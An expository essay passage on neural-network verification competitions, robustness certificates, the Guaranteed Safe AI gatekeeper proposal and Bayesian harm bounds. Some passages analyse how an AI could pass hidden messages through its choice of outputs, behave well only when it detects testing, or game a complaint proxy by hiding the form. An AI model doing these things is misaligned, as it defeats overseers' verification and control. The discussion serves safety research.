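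Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five had 28 between them, including one for α,β-CROWN. These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. But they could also leave some out, because the organisers do not know the right answer for most problems. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and if no tool can, a false proof earns full points.

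A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the next best tool. This could be an advance, but the people who built this set had removed the problems for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. Zhou and colleagues note that another tool, Marabou, also reported 100% on these transformers in 2023, and that its result turned out to be unsound. We can't tell from the competition's scores whether ACT's proofs are correct.

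Rounding also makes it hard to say what a valid counterexample is. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could be right. Since 2026, they have required the input to meet the constraints exactly, and they run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools are not penalised.

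Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The reference software rounds too, so a borderline case might come out differently on another computer. Using a fixed version makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the software. The competition now satisfies the assumption about the computing environment by choosing one environment, as Szász and colleagues recommend, and its verdicts on borderline cases apply only to that environment.

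In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4. Some verifiers already output such proofs, although the checker would still need to use the right arithmetic.

### What is a robustness certificate worth?

Suppose now that the arithmetic matches and the verifier is right. What has the owner of the network gained?

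The competition's report gives results for some of the best networks that researchers have trained to be both accurate and provably robust. One of them, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, labels 83.54% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.04%, the label is correct and provably stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 2 levels. Training for robustness to larger changes lowers accuracy considerably. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 levels labels 57.19% correctly, and for 35.49% the label is correct and provably stays the same.

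Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend this research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp stands for a family of ways to measure distance, including both of those used above.) They prove that an attacker who changes each picture by no more than $\varepsilon$ cannot push the network's accuracy below the share of pictures on which it is correct and provably robust. That share was 66.04% on the 10,000 test pictures. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence lowers the guaranteed minimum by about 1.2 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

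The theorem assumes that pictures with different true labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that a change of up to $\varepsilon$ never alters the true label. Mangal and colleagues call these premises mild, and for changes of 2 levels they surely are, since a change that small cannot turn a cat into a dog. The theorem also assumes that the pictures in use resemble the test pictures and that the attacker stays within $\varepsilon$. Most of the difficulty lies in these last two premises. The first is a usual problem with any test, and whether the second holds depends on the attacker.

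Within those premises the result is strong, because a certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Before certification, defenders repeatedly published ways to protect networks, and attackers broke them. A certificate can also protect a network in use. Suppose an attacker changes a picture $x_0$ into $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and a verifier certifies the network at $x$. Then $x_0$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the network gives both the same label and the attack has failed.

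Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but think people will misread it. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it does not show that the original label is right. They describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which a verifier can certify as perfectly robust everywhere even though it is useless. An attacked picture can also get a certificate. If somebody changes the pixels in a picture of a panda by 10 levels so that the network labels it a gibbon, the altered picture may be far enough inside the "gibbon" region for a verifier to certify the wrong label against changes of up to 2 levels.

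The 66.04% figure doesn't have this weakness, because it includes only pictures that the network labels correctly. But the researchers could identify those pictures only because people had already labelled the test set. Nobody has the true label for a new picture, which is why the network is needed.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that real attackers can rotate or shift a picture instead. Mangal and colleagues themselves mention stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker leaves most pixels unchanged but changes the rest completely, so it exceeds any limit of a few levels per pixel. Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where a search would fail. For all these reasons, Cullen and colleagues say that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

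Mangal and colleagues reply to part of this in advance. They present robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for networks in critical uses. If a change that no person can see alters the answer, the network must rely on something that has no meaning for people. They also ask what a better property would be, but nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once, and the certificate would be unsound. The same methods do work for some other changes, such as rotations, where a verifier can treat the angle as the input and limit its range.

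I-beam-style minimum requirements of this sort are common in engineering, and they work in one direction only.

Failing a robustness check is good evidence that something is wrong with a network, but passing one is weak evidence that the network is safe, just as a steel beam that passes its load test can still end up in a badly designed building. Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that owners who believe they have a guarantee will neglect other precautions. This is a claim about how people behave, and they support it with an argument but no data.

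Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict. If pictures with different labels are far enough apart, a function that is both perfectly accurate and robust must exist. This is true, but knowing that the function exists isn't enough to train a network that comes close to it, and judging by the figures above, researchers still seem far from doing so.

Certificates help a little for the delivery robot with a camera. The proof that it stops in time assumes that the network detects every obstacle from 10 m away. Each certificate covers only one photograph and others nearly identical to it. If the robot moves by a hand's breadth, or the sun comes out, many pixels change by far more than 2 levels, and the certificate no longer applies. The network may also miss a glass door in a photograph and in all the nearly identical ones, in which case it counts as robust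 there even though it is wrong.

### Properties that are closer to what people want

Some problems in the competition replace pixel changes with changes that really occur. One set asks whether a network still recognises objects in a room when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

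Another set uses language networks that decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, or whether a question calls for medical advice that a chatbot should handle with care. Researchers took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, including misspellings and paraphrases. An existing language model turned each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. The researchers drew the smallest box containing these points, and verifiers had to prove that a small network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

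This is a clever way to translate meaning into geometry, but it assumes the hard part. The proof covers a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase falls inside the box, and nobody has proved that it will. The language model that produces the numbers is also unverified. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so a refuted property may still hold for all actual sentences.

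The collision-avoidance networks come closest to a property that matters in itself. Their inputs are five numbers that describe where two aircraft are and how they are moving, rather than pixels, so engineers can state the properties precisely. A typical property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The tools proved 139 such properties and found violations of the other 47, and both kinds of result are useful. But each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Whether the aircraft collide depends on how the pilot responds, how fast the aircraft turns and what the network advises next.

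### When a network steers

To prove that a vehicle stays safe, one has to model the whole loop: the network sees something and gives a command, the vehicle moves, and the network then sees something else. A simple case shows what this adds. A car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane. Once a second, the controller steers it back by half of that distance, and a gust of wind pushes it sideways by $w$ metres:

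$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5x + w$$

We can follow the range of possible positions from one second to the next, but loose bounds do much more harm here than in a single calculation because each step starts from the result of the last. Suppose there is no wind and the car starts within 1 m of the centre. If we track only the ranges, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the correction in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so the next position lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten seconds, the computed range extends 57 m to either side, although the real car is less than a millimetre from the centre. Tools for such loops therefore need to track how the correction depends on the position.

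Even with exact bounds, following the car for ten seconds proves nothing about the eleventh. A better approach is to find a set of safe positions that the car can never leave. Take all positions within 1 m of the centre. If the wind never pushes the car more than 0.5 m in a second, the next position is at most $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ m from the centre. So a car that starts in this set stays in it forever, and proving this requires checking only one step. But this proof adds an assumption about the wind. With gusts of 0.6 m, a car at the edge of the set could end up 1.1 m from the centre.

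Now let a neural network estimate the car's position from a camera, with an error of up to $E$ metres. The controller corrects half of what the network reports, so the error adds up to $0.5E$ to the next position. With gusts of up to $W$ metres, the car stays within 1 m as long as

$$0.5E + W \le 0.5$$

If gusts can reach 0.3 m, the network must never be wrong by more than 0.4 m. This bound gives engineers an accuracy target, but a robustness certificate does not show that the network meets it. A network that always reports "in the centre" is perfectly robust, yet the car would drift with the wind until it left the road. Mangal and colleagues connect robustness to safety by citing work on vision-based vehicles in which more accurate networks led to stronger safety guarantees for the whole system, and networks tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. But this correlation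 does not establish the inequality, which requires an error bound that always holds.

The competition now includes problems of this kind. One set covers standard control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. The proposers combine the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into a single network, and ask whether the system can ever leave a given set of safe states. Three tools solved all 12 problems and found that the property held in six and failed in six.

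Proving properties of whole control loops over whole ranges of states is a much greater achievement than proving robustness around single photographs. But these proofs apply to a real system only as far as the equations of motion describe it accurately. In another set of problems, on the stability of a small drone, the proposers replaced the equations with a second neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion, to make verification easier. Two tools solved all 80 problems, but their proofs apply to the imitating network. To extend them to the equations, and then to a real drone, someone would have to bound the difference at each step and show that the proof has enough margin to tolerate it. For a drone, engineers can measure much of this difference in flight tests.

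Cameras are harder to model than motion, because the model has to predict what the network will see from each position. One set of competition problems involves an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network comes from earlier work by Sydney Katz and three co-authors, who trained an image generator to produce the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that stand for everything else in the surroundings. They joined the generator to the controller, so a verifier handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The competing tools had to determine whether the controller always stays close to a simpler formula, which could then replace it in an analysis of the loop. Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

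This simplification is ingenious. The generator is in effect a small world model, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI need world models on a far larger scale. The proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce within the chosen limits, but no others, so they do not cover snow-covered taxiways if the generator cannot produce pictures of them.

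## What must guaranteed safe AI assume about the world and about harm?

The picture generator for taxiways needs only four numbers because it covers one kind of scene. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of proof for AI systems that diagnose diseases, screen DNA orders or stabilise the climate, and eventually for systems more capable than people. Its seventeen co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2023 that people could control very capable AI only if it was provably safe.

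### How the gatekeeper works

In this design, the AI acts on the world only through a gatekeeper made up of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI proposes an output, such as a delivery schedule or a program that steers a machine. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow from that output, and compares this with the safety specification. The output goes ahead only if the verifier proves that it meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is low enough.

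The gatekeeper checks only what the AI proposes, much as a teacher can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the pupil solved it. This answers a common objection, made in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the parameters of AI models are "completely intractable" to reason about, since even a small model has a few billion of them. The approach works for short, precise outputs. If the output is itself a large neural network, the limits of network verifiers apply again.

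An AI could also use its choice among acceptable outputs to pass a hidden message to another system. Defenders of the proposal suggest also requiring a proof that no other output meets the specification. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many good answers, so designers would often have to settle for limiting how much choice the AI has.

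Dalrymple and colleagues also define the framework formally. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ the things it can observe. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes and which state comes next. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a model $m$. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range.

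Dalrymple and colleagues connect this definition to the real world only through a condition stated in words. The model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its surroundings that matter to the specification, and should overapproximate them if feasible. The framework's biggest assumption is that the model meets this condition, and the verifier cannot check that. For this reason, *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit".

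### What is left to trust in a world model?

How much of the problem has moved into the assumptions depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if people managed to build it. The last column of this table adds what people would still have to take on trust.

| Level | World model | Left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | That the world resembles the training data |
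| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Its predictions wherever nobody has tested them |
| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to known scientific ones | That an AI which does well on known theories also does well where there are none |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | That the experts noticed every serious mistake and omission |
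| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws, and the description of what is physically there |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

Level 5 has limited use despite its appeal, because hardly any safety property holds in every possible world. A program can provably return a sorted list whatever happens outside the computer. Nobody can prove in this way that a robot will not hurt anyone, because in some possible worlds its slightest movement sets off a bomb.

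At level 4, a *sound abstraction* is a simple model that overapproximates a detailed one. The detailed model might track every atom in the robot's brakes, and the simple one only the robot's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The simple model must allow for every speed and distance that the atoms' behavior could produce in one step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider today's physics completely accurate within certain domains, and propose that the specification forbid the system from leaving them. They expect the main obstacle to be the enormous amount of computation required.

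Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal starts from this level. They would first prove, from physics, that simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors meet their specifications, and then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. They include the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Their devices would erase their secret keys if they detected tampering. Users would then have to trust only a few physical claims about the computer's parts, instead of the whole computer, and engineers can test those claims.

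Living things are much harder to model. One critic of both proposals pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs a starting state, and when researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Defenders reply that safety seldom requires such detail. Showing that a bath will not overflow requires an upper limit on the inflow and a lower limit on the drainage, but not the position of every water molecule.

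The critic also doubted that proofs cover physical outcomes at all. The engineers of the Mars rover Perseverance used a formal tool to show that its landing software was free of internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths. This is a fair warning about proofs that cover only software, but the delivery robot's proof covers a physical outcome, based on premises that engineers can measure.

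### How wrong can the model be?

Since no model of a complicated setting is perfect, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest carrying the doubt through to the guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that a verifier has proved the AI safe in the model for $n$ steps. In the real world, the AI is then safe for those $n$ steps with probability at least

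$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Each step goes as modelled with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the formula multiplies $n$ factors of $1-\varepsilon$, one for each step. For 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ gives 0.99, but $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives only 0.37, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports very little assurance over the whole run. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, because a mistaken prediction does not always lead to harm.

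Multiplying is valid only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step *given that all earlier steps went right*. Suppose a robot's daily route takes 1,000 steps and passes exactly one glass door, which the building's managers move to a random place on the route each night. If the model is wrong only at the door, the probability of an error at any particular step is 0.001. Yet the model is wrong once on every trip, so the probability that it is right throughout is 0, not 0.37. If the first 999 steps pass without an error, the last is certain to have one. When we know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed minimum drops to $1 - n\varepsilon$. For 1,000 steps, that is 0 if $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which guarantees nothing, but 0.99 if $\varepsilon = 0.00001$.

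Somebody has to measure $\varepsilon$ or argue for a value, because the proof doesn't supply one. About 300,000 independent steps without an error would give 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00001, and that test is practical for a robot. Longer operation requires far more testing. For a robot that takes one step per second to have a 99% chance of getting through a year, $\varepsilon$ must be no more than about one in three billion. Confirming that would take some 300 years of driving without an error, or one year with 300 robots.

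Conditions will also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will itself create new situations, and that designers should assume this from the start. An AI's search for good plans adds to the problem. Suppose the model overrates one plan in 1,000 and is right about the rest, and the AI compares 1,000 unrelated plans. The chance that the model overrates at least one of them is 63%, and the AI may well rank one of those plans first. An error rate measured on randomly chosen plans is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to be wrong about the plan the AI selects.

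### Models that leave behaviour open

The defenders' main answer to imperfect models is to build weaker assumptions into them. A *nondeterministic* model lists possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check that every one is acceptable. A model can also give a probability as a range. If the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road is between 1% and 3%, the verifier has to allow for 3%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterministic models for people in particular, because they doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable.

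The delivery robot shows how well this can work and what it costs. Let people walk in any direction at up to $u$ metres per second. The robot should be standing still before anyone can touch it. While it brakes from speed $v$ at 5 m/s², it covers $v^2/10$ metres, and a person walking towards it covers $uv/5$. With a sensor range of 15 m, the robot is safe if

$$\frac{v^2}{10} + \frac{uv}{5} \le 15$$

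At its usual 10 m/s, the robot passes this test for people who walk at up to 2 m/s, because 10 + 4 is less than 15. The test doesn't require predicting where anyone will go. The robot must slow to 9.6 m/s to cover joggers at 3 m/s, and to 5.8 m/s to cover sprinters at 10 m/s. If the model sets no limit on how fast people move, the only speed that passes is zero. The proof is then sound and covers everyone, but the robot can't make deliveries.

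A model for a physical robot can leave people's movements open without allowing everything, because people's running speeds have a well-known limit. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how people respond to words. Suppose a gatekeeper checks a chatbot's messages using a model that allows readers to react in any way. Some possible reader attacks a neighbour after reading a weather forecast, so the verifier must reject the forecast and every other message. The verifier can approve a message only if the model rules out some reactions, but people wanted the proof to establish which reactions a message can cause.

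One critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build overapproximations of this kind that are both sound and non-vacuous. That criticism is too strong for robots and probably for power grids, but nobody has shown that it is wrong for conversation. At least one prominent defender agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and would use it in areas that science already understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The critic's underlying complaint is that advocates cite such areas to show that the method is feasible, but cite general-purpose AI to explain why it matters.

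DNA synthesis is an intermediate case. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the genetic material inside people does. Defenders reply that the machine need only refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove today that a machine does this. The board would still have to make the biological judgments, but only about a finite list of sequences instead of everything the machine could make.

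A more ambitious reply is to check whether any protein encoded in a sequence could help a virus enter a human cell, and to reject every sequence that might. This overapproximates the danger of infection, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, and its defenders admit that it is not yet possible.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

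Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications in the same way as world models.

| Level | Specification | Left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | That they recognise harm, and look at the cases where it occurs |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The AI's reading of the rules |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | That these properties cover the dangers that matter |
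| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | That the networks recognise them correctly, even in plans that an AI has optimised |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | The auditors, and that the parts add up to what people meant |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | That the writers foresaw the cases that matter |
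| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | That such an encoding exists and that this is it |

A higher-level specification would give more safety, but the assumption that we have one is harder to establish. Anyone who had a level 7 specification would already have solved most of the problem.

Level 3 is routine in engineering, and it covers more cases than one might expect. Pedestrians are as hard to define in pixels as obstacles are, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is easy to specify for the car as a whole if the world model contains pedestrians as objects with positions. This closes the gap in the specification, but the world model must then describe when the camera will miss someone.

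A general rule against harm is much more difficult. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but applying them requires choosing what to compare an outcome with. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. If an AI runs an electricity grid in a heatwave, and doing nothing would black out the whole city, a plan that cuts off one district passes this test. The same plan fails if it is compared with what a competent human operator could have done, which is keep everyone connected. No proof can settle which comparison is right. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to collective deliberation.

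A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. The world model then matters less, but someone has to find out what the AI believes, which nobody can do reliably for a black-box system.

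Designers can also try to learn the specification from people's behaviour. Suppose a customer always buys tea instead of coffee. The customer may prefer tea slightly or strongly, or may enjoy coffee more but buy tea out of habit, and no number of further tea purchases will show which is true. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data leave this sort of ambiguity even when the amount of data is unlimited, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to what they assume about how people choose. The learned specification is also usually unreadable, so an audit won't catch a mistake in it.

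A measurable stand-in for harm, or *proxy*, can fail when an AI optimises against it. In an ordinary delivery company, the number of complaints is a reasonable guide to how much harm the robots do. But an AI that must minimise complaints could do so by making the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the incentive to do this by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "at most five complaints a month", so that it gains nothing from pushing the number lower. This helps, but the AI usually has another goal too, such as making more deliveries. If driving faster would bring more deliveries but also a sixth complaint, the AI again has a reason to hide the form.

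### What if the model turns out to be wrong?

In addition to the model, defenders want a *runtime monitor*, like the ones Mitsch and colleagues made for robots, that switches to a simpler backup controller when observations don't match the model. One critic thought this was an excellent idea but asked why anyone who had a guarantee would need it. They would need it to check whether the guarantee's premises hold.

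A backup can also reduce what the proof has to assume. Suppose an unpredictable AI drives the delivery robot, and the gatekeeper approves its commands for half a second at a time. With 15 m of clear floor ahead and a speed of 10 m/s, the robot will still have 10 m after the next half second, which is just enough to stop, so the AI may hold its speed. If the next command would leave less than the stopping distance, the backup brakes at once. The gatekeeper has to predict only half a second ahead and needs no information about where the AI is going or why. It still relies on the same brakes and sensor as before.

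This is among the approach's best ideas, but it requires a safe state that the backup can reach in time. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a car on a motorway cannot simply switch off its controller. A chatbot's message cannot be undone once somebody has read it. Monitors are also limited by what they measure. If the camera misses a glass door, its pictures match a model with no door, and the monitor detects no problem until the robot hits it.

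Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for short periods and verifying it again before each one. For a period of 10 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the error formula gives 0.99 instead of 0.37. But 100 such periods add up to 1,000 steps, and $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37 again. Short periods help in the long run only if new observations make the model more accurate, as tomorrow's weather forecast is more accurate than next month's. They don't help with harm that appears after the period ends, such as the side effects of a drug the AI recommended.

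### Does every other strategy assume just as much?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that it would count against every safety strategy. All safety strategies rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

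A company that cites a million miles without an accident as evidence that its self-driving cars are safe assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic. That may be false, because human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The company could easily publish its safety record without mentioning this assumption.

Explicitness helps less than it seems to, though. The delivery robot's model doesn't state that no trolleys come out of side doors, so a reader has to know about trolleys to notice that they are missing. Nobody can read a trained simulator at level 1, so it is no more explicit than a test record. The argument for explicitness works best for models that people can audit, because these give regulators and rival experts something definite to dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the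 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The last step of the argument does not follow. Doctors had good evidence that many drugs were safe enough long before anyone knew how they worked. A drug trial assumes that future patients resemble the participants, which is far easier to defend than a complete model of the human body. Unlike a drug, an AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, which would make it false to assume that its behavior in use will resemble its behavior in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason that testing alone will not be enough. The case for a world model is therefore strongest for AI that could deceive its testers, but such an AI would probably also be the hardest to model.

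They also argue that good models must be possible because an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. But a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, and it can choose one that avoids whatever it finds unpredictable. The verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. People must also be able to check that model, while the AI's own knowledge could be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI. That is encouraging for systems whose rules people wrote, such as software.

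### What people have built so far

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that a gatekeeper could make advanced AI safe to use in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

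ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped an £18 million strand for training specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency then cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

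The reasons for this change show that the programme also depends on owners running their AI behind a gatekeeper, a premise that appears in no theorem. The programme had assumed that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, and ARIA now calls that hypothesis false. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* had predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that AI confined to producing verified software would lose out to general AI, and that anyone could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next step.

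Cybersecurity suits the method much better than the climate does. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals, worth £20 million, argues that attacks carried out purely by sending data to a computer fall within a limited range that can be described. If engineers can specify what the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, these attacks have no vulnerability to exploit. The call cites an American programme in which systems hardened in this way, including the controls of a crewed helicopter, withstood determined attacks. But attackers also trick employees and tamper with suppliers, and the call estimates that only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that the proofs address.

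The call also states that the specification and the description of possible attacks may be incomplete, and that trusted parts may fail in use. ARIA therefore plans to fund three to six teams to build and verify software and one independent team to break it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders get six weeks, the attackers one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. This is a sensible way to test premises that no verifier can check, although a week without a successful attack is weak evidence that none is possible.

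ARIA intended the first projects to start in September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October as the next deadline for proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page does not yet name the successful teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some of the theory projects as ended and others as continuing, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

Outside the programme, verification of software and hardware is moving quickly. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca describes an AI agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is writing a formal description of the instruction language of Nvidia's graphics processors, so that people can prove things about the programs that AI systems run on. One critic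 had expected AI to give major help with modelling and specification only once it was far more capable than people. That already looks too pessimistic for computers, though the question is still open for bodies and societies.

The same critic asked how a buyer could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are using online. Defenders suggest using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann still lists this as an open problem.

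The project closest to the original vision concerns the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems that use these models. A warehouse's stock and delivery times are measurable, so the team can compare the models with what actually happens.

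## What do guarantees for learning agents assume about a world they do not know?

People can correct a model of a warehouse by comparing it with the real one. A learning agent makes such corrections itself, starting with many hypotheses about the world and using data to decide how much weight to give each one.

The standard way to do this is *Bayesian updating*. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting weight, its *prior*, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. Suppose an agent is estimating how often a delivery robot's brakes fail. It considers two hypotheses, failure on 1% of days and failure on 2% of days, with a weight of 0.5 each. A day without a failure multiplies the first weight by 0.99 and the second by 0.98. After a year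 without failures, the 1% hypothesis has 97.6% of the weight.

If a Bayesian agent starts by giving a hypothesis probability 0, it will keep it at 0 whatever it observes. Most guarantees for such agents therefore assume *realizability*, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines as the agent's prior giving the true world at least some probability.

### The most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible

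In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the gatekeeper's hand-made world model with a learner of this kind. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the committee votes, the others may outvote that member. If it always follows whoever predicts the most harm, it never underestimates the danger, but one paranoid member can block everything. The compromise is to follow the most cautious member whose theory is still plausible.

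Suppose three hypotheses about an action remain:

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 1% |
| C | 0.01 | 40% |

The weighted average is about 0.6%. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues instead pick the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Here that is C, so the bound is 40%. They proved that, if the true hypothesis has a non-zero prior weight, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm from some point onwards. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest weight, so another hypothesis can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. But the theorem does not establish when that point comes, so an operator cannot use it to tell whether today's bound is valid.

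An agent's own choices affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. A second result drops that assumption. The weight of the truth may now go up and down, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The agent keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. If $I_\alpha$ is the set it keeps and $i^*$ is the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

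$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid i) \quad \text{provided} \quad \alpha < \delta\, P(i^*)$$

In the table, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps A and B and gives a bound of 1%, while $\alpha = 0.005$ keeps all three and gives 40%.

The condition depends on the prior weight of the truth, $P(i^*)$, so a weight above zero isn't enough. Somebody has to choose an $\alpha$ below $\delta P(i^*)$ without knowing which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a certain limit sets off an explosion. The agent considered 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the agent rejected almost every action and earned little. Intermediate values did about as well as the simple weighted average, and with large values the agent usually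 underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

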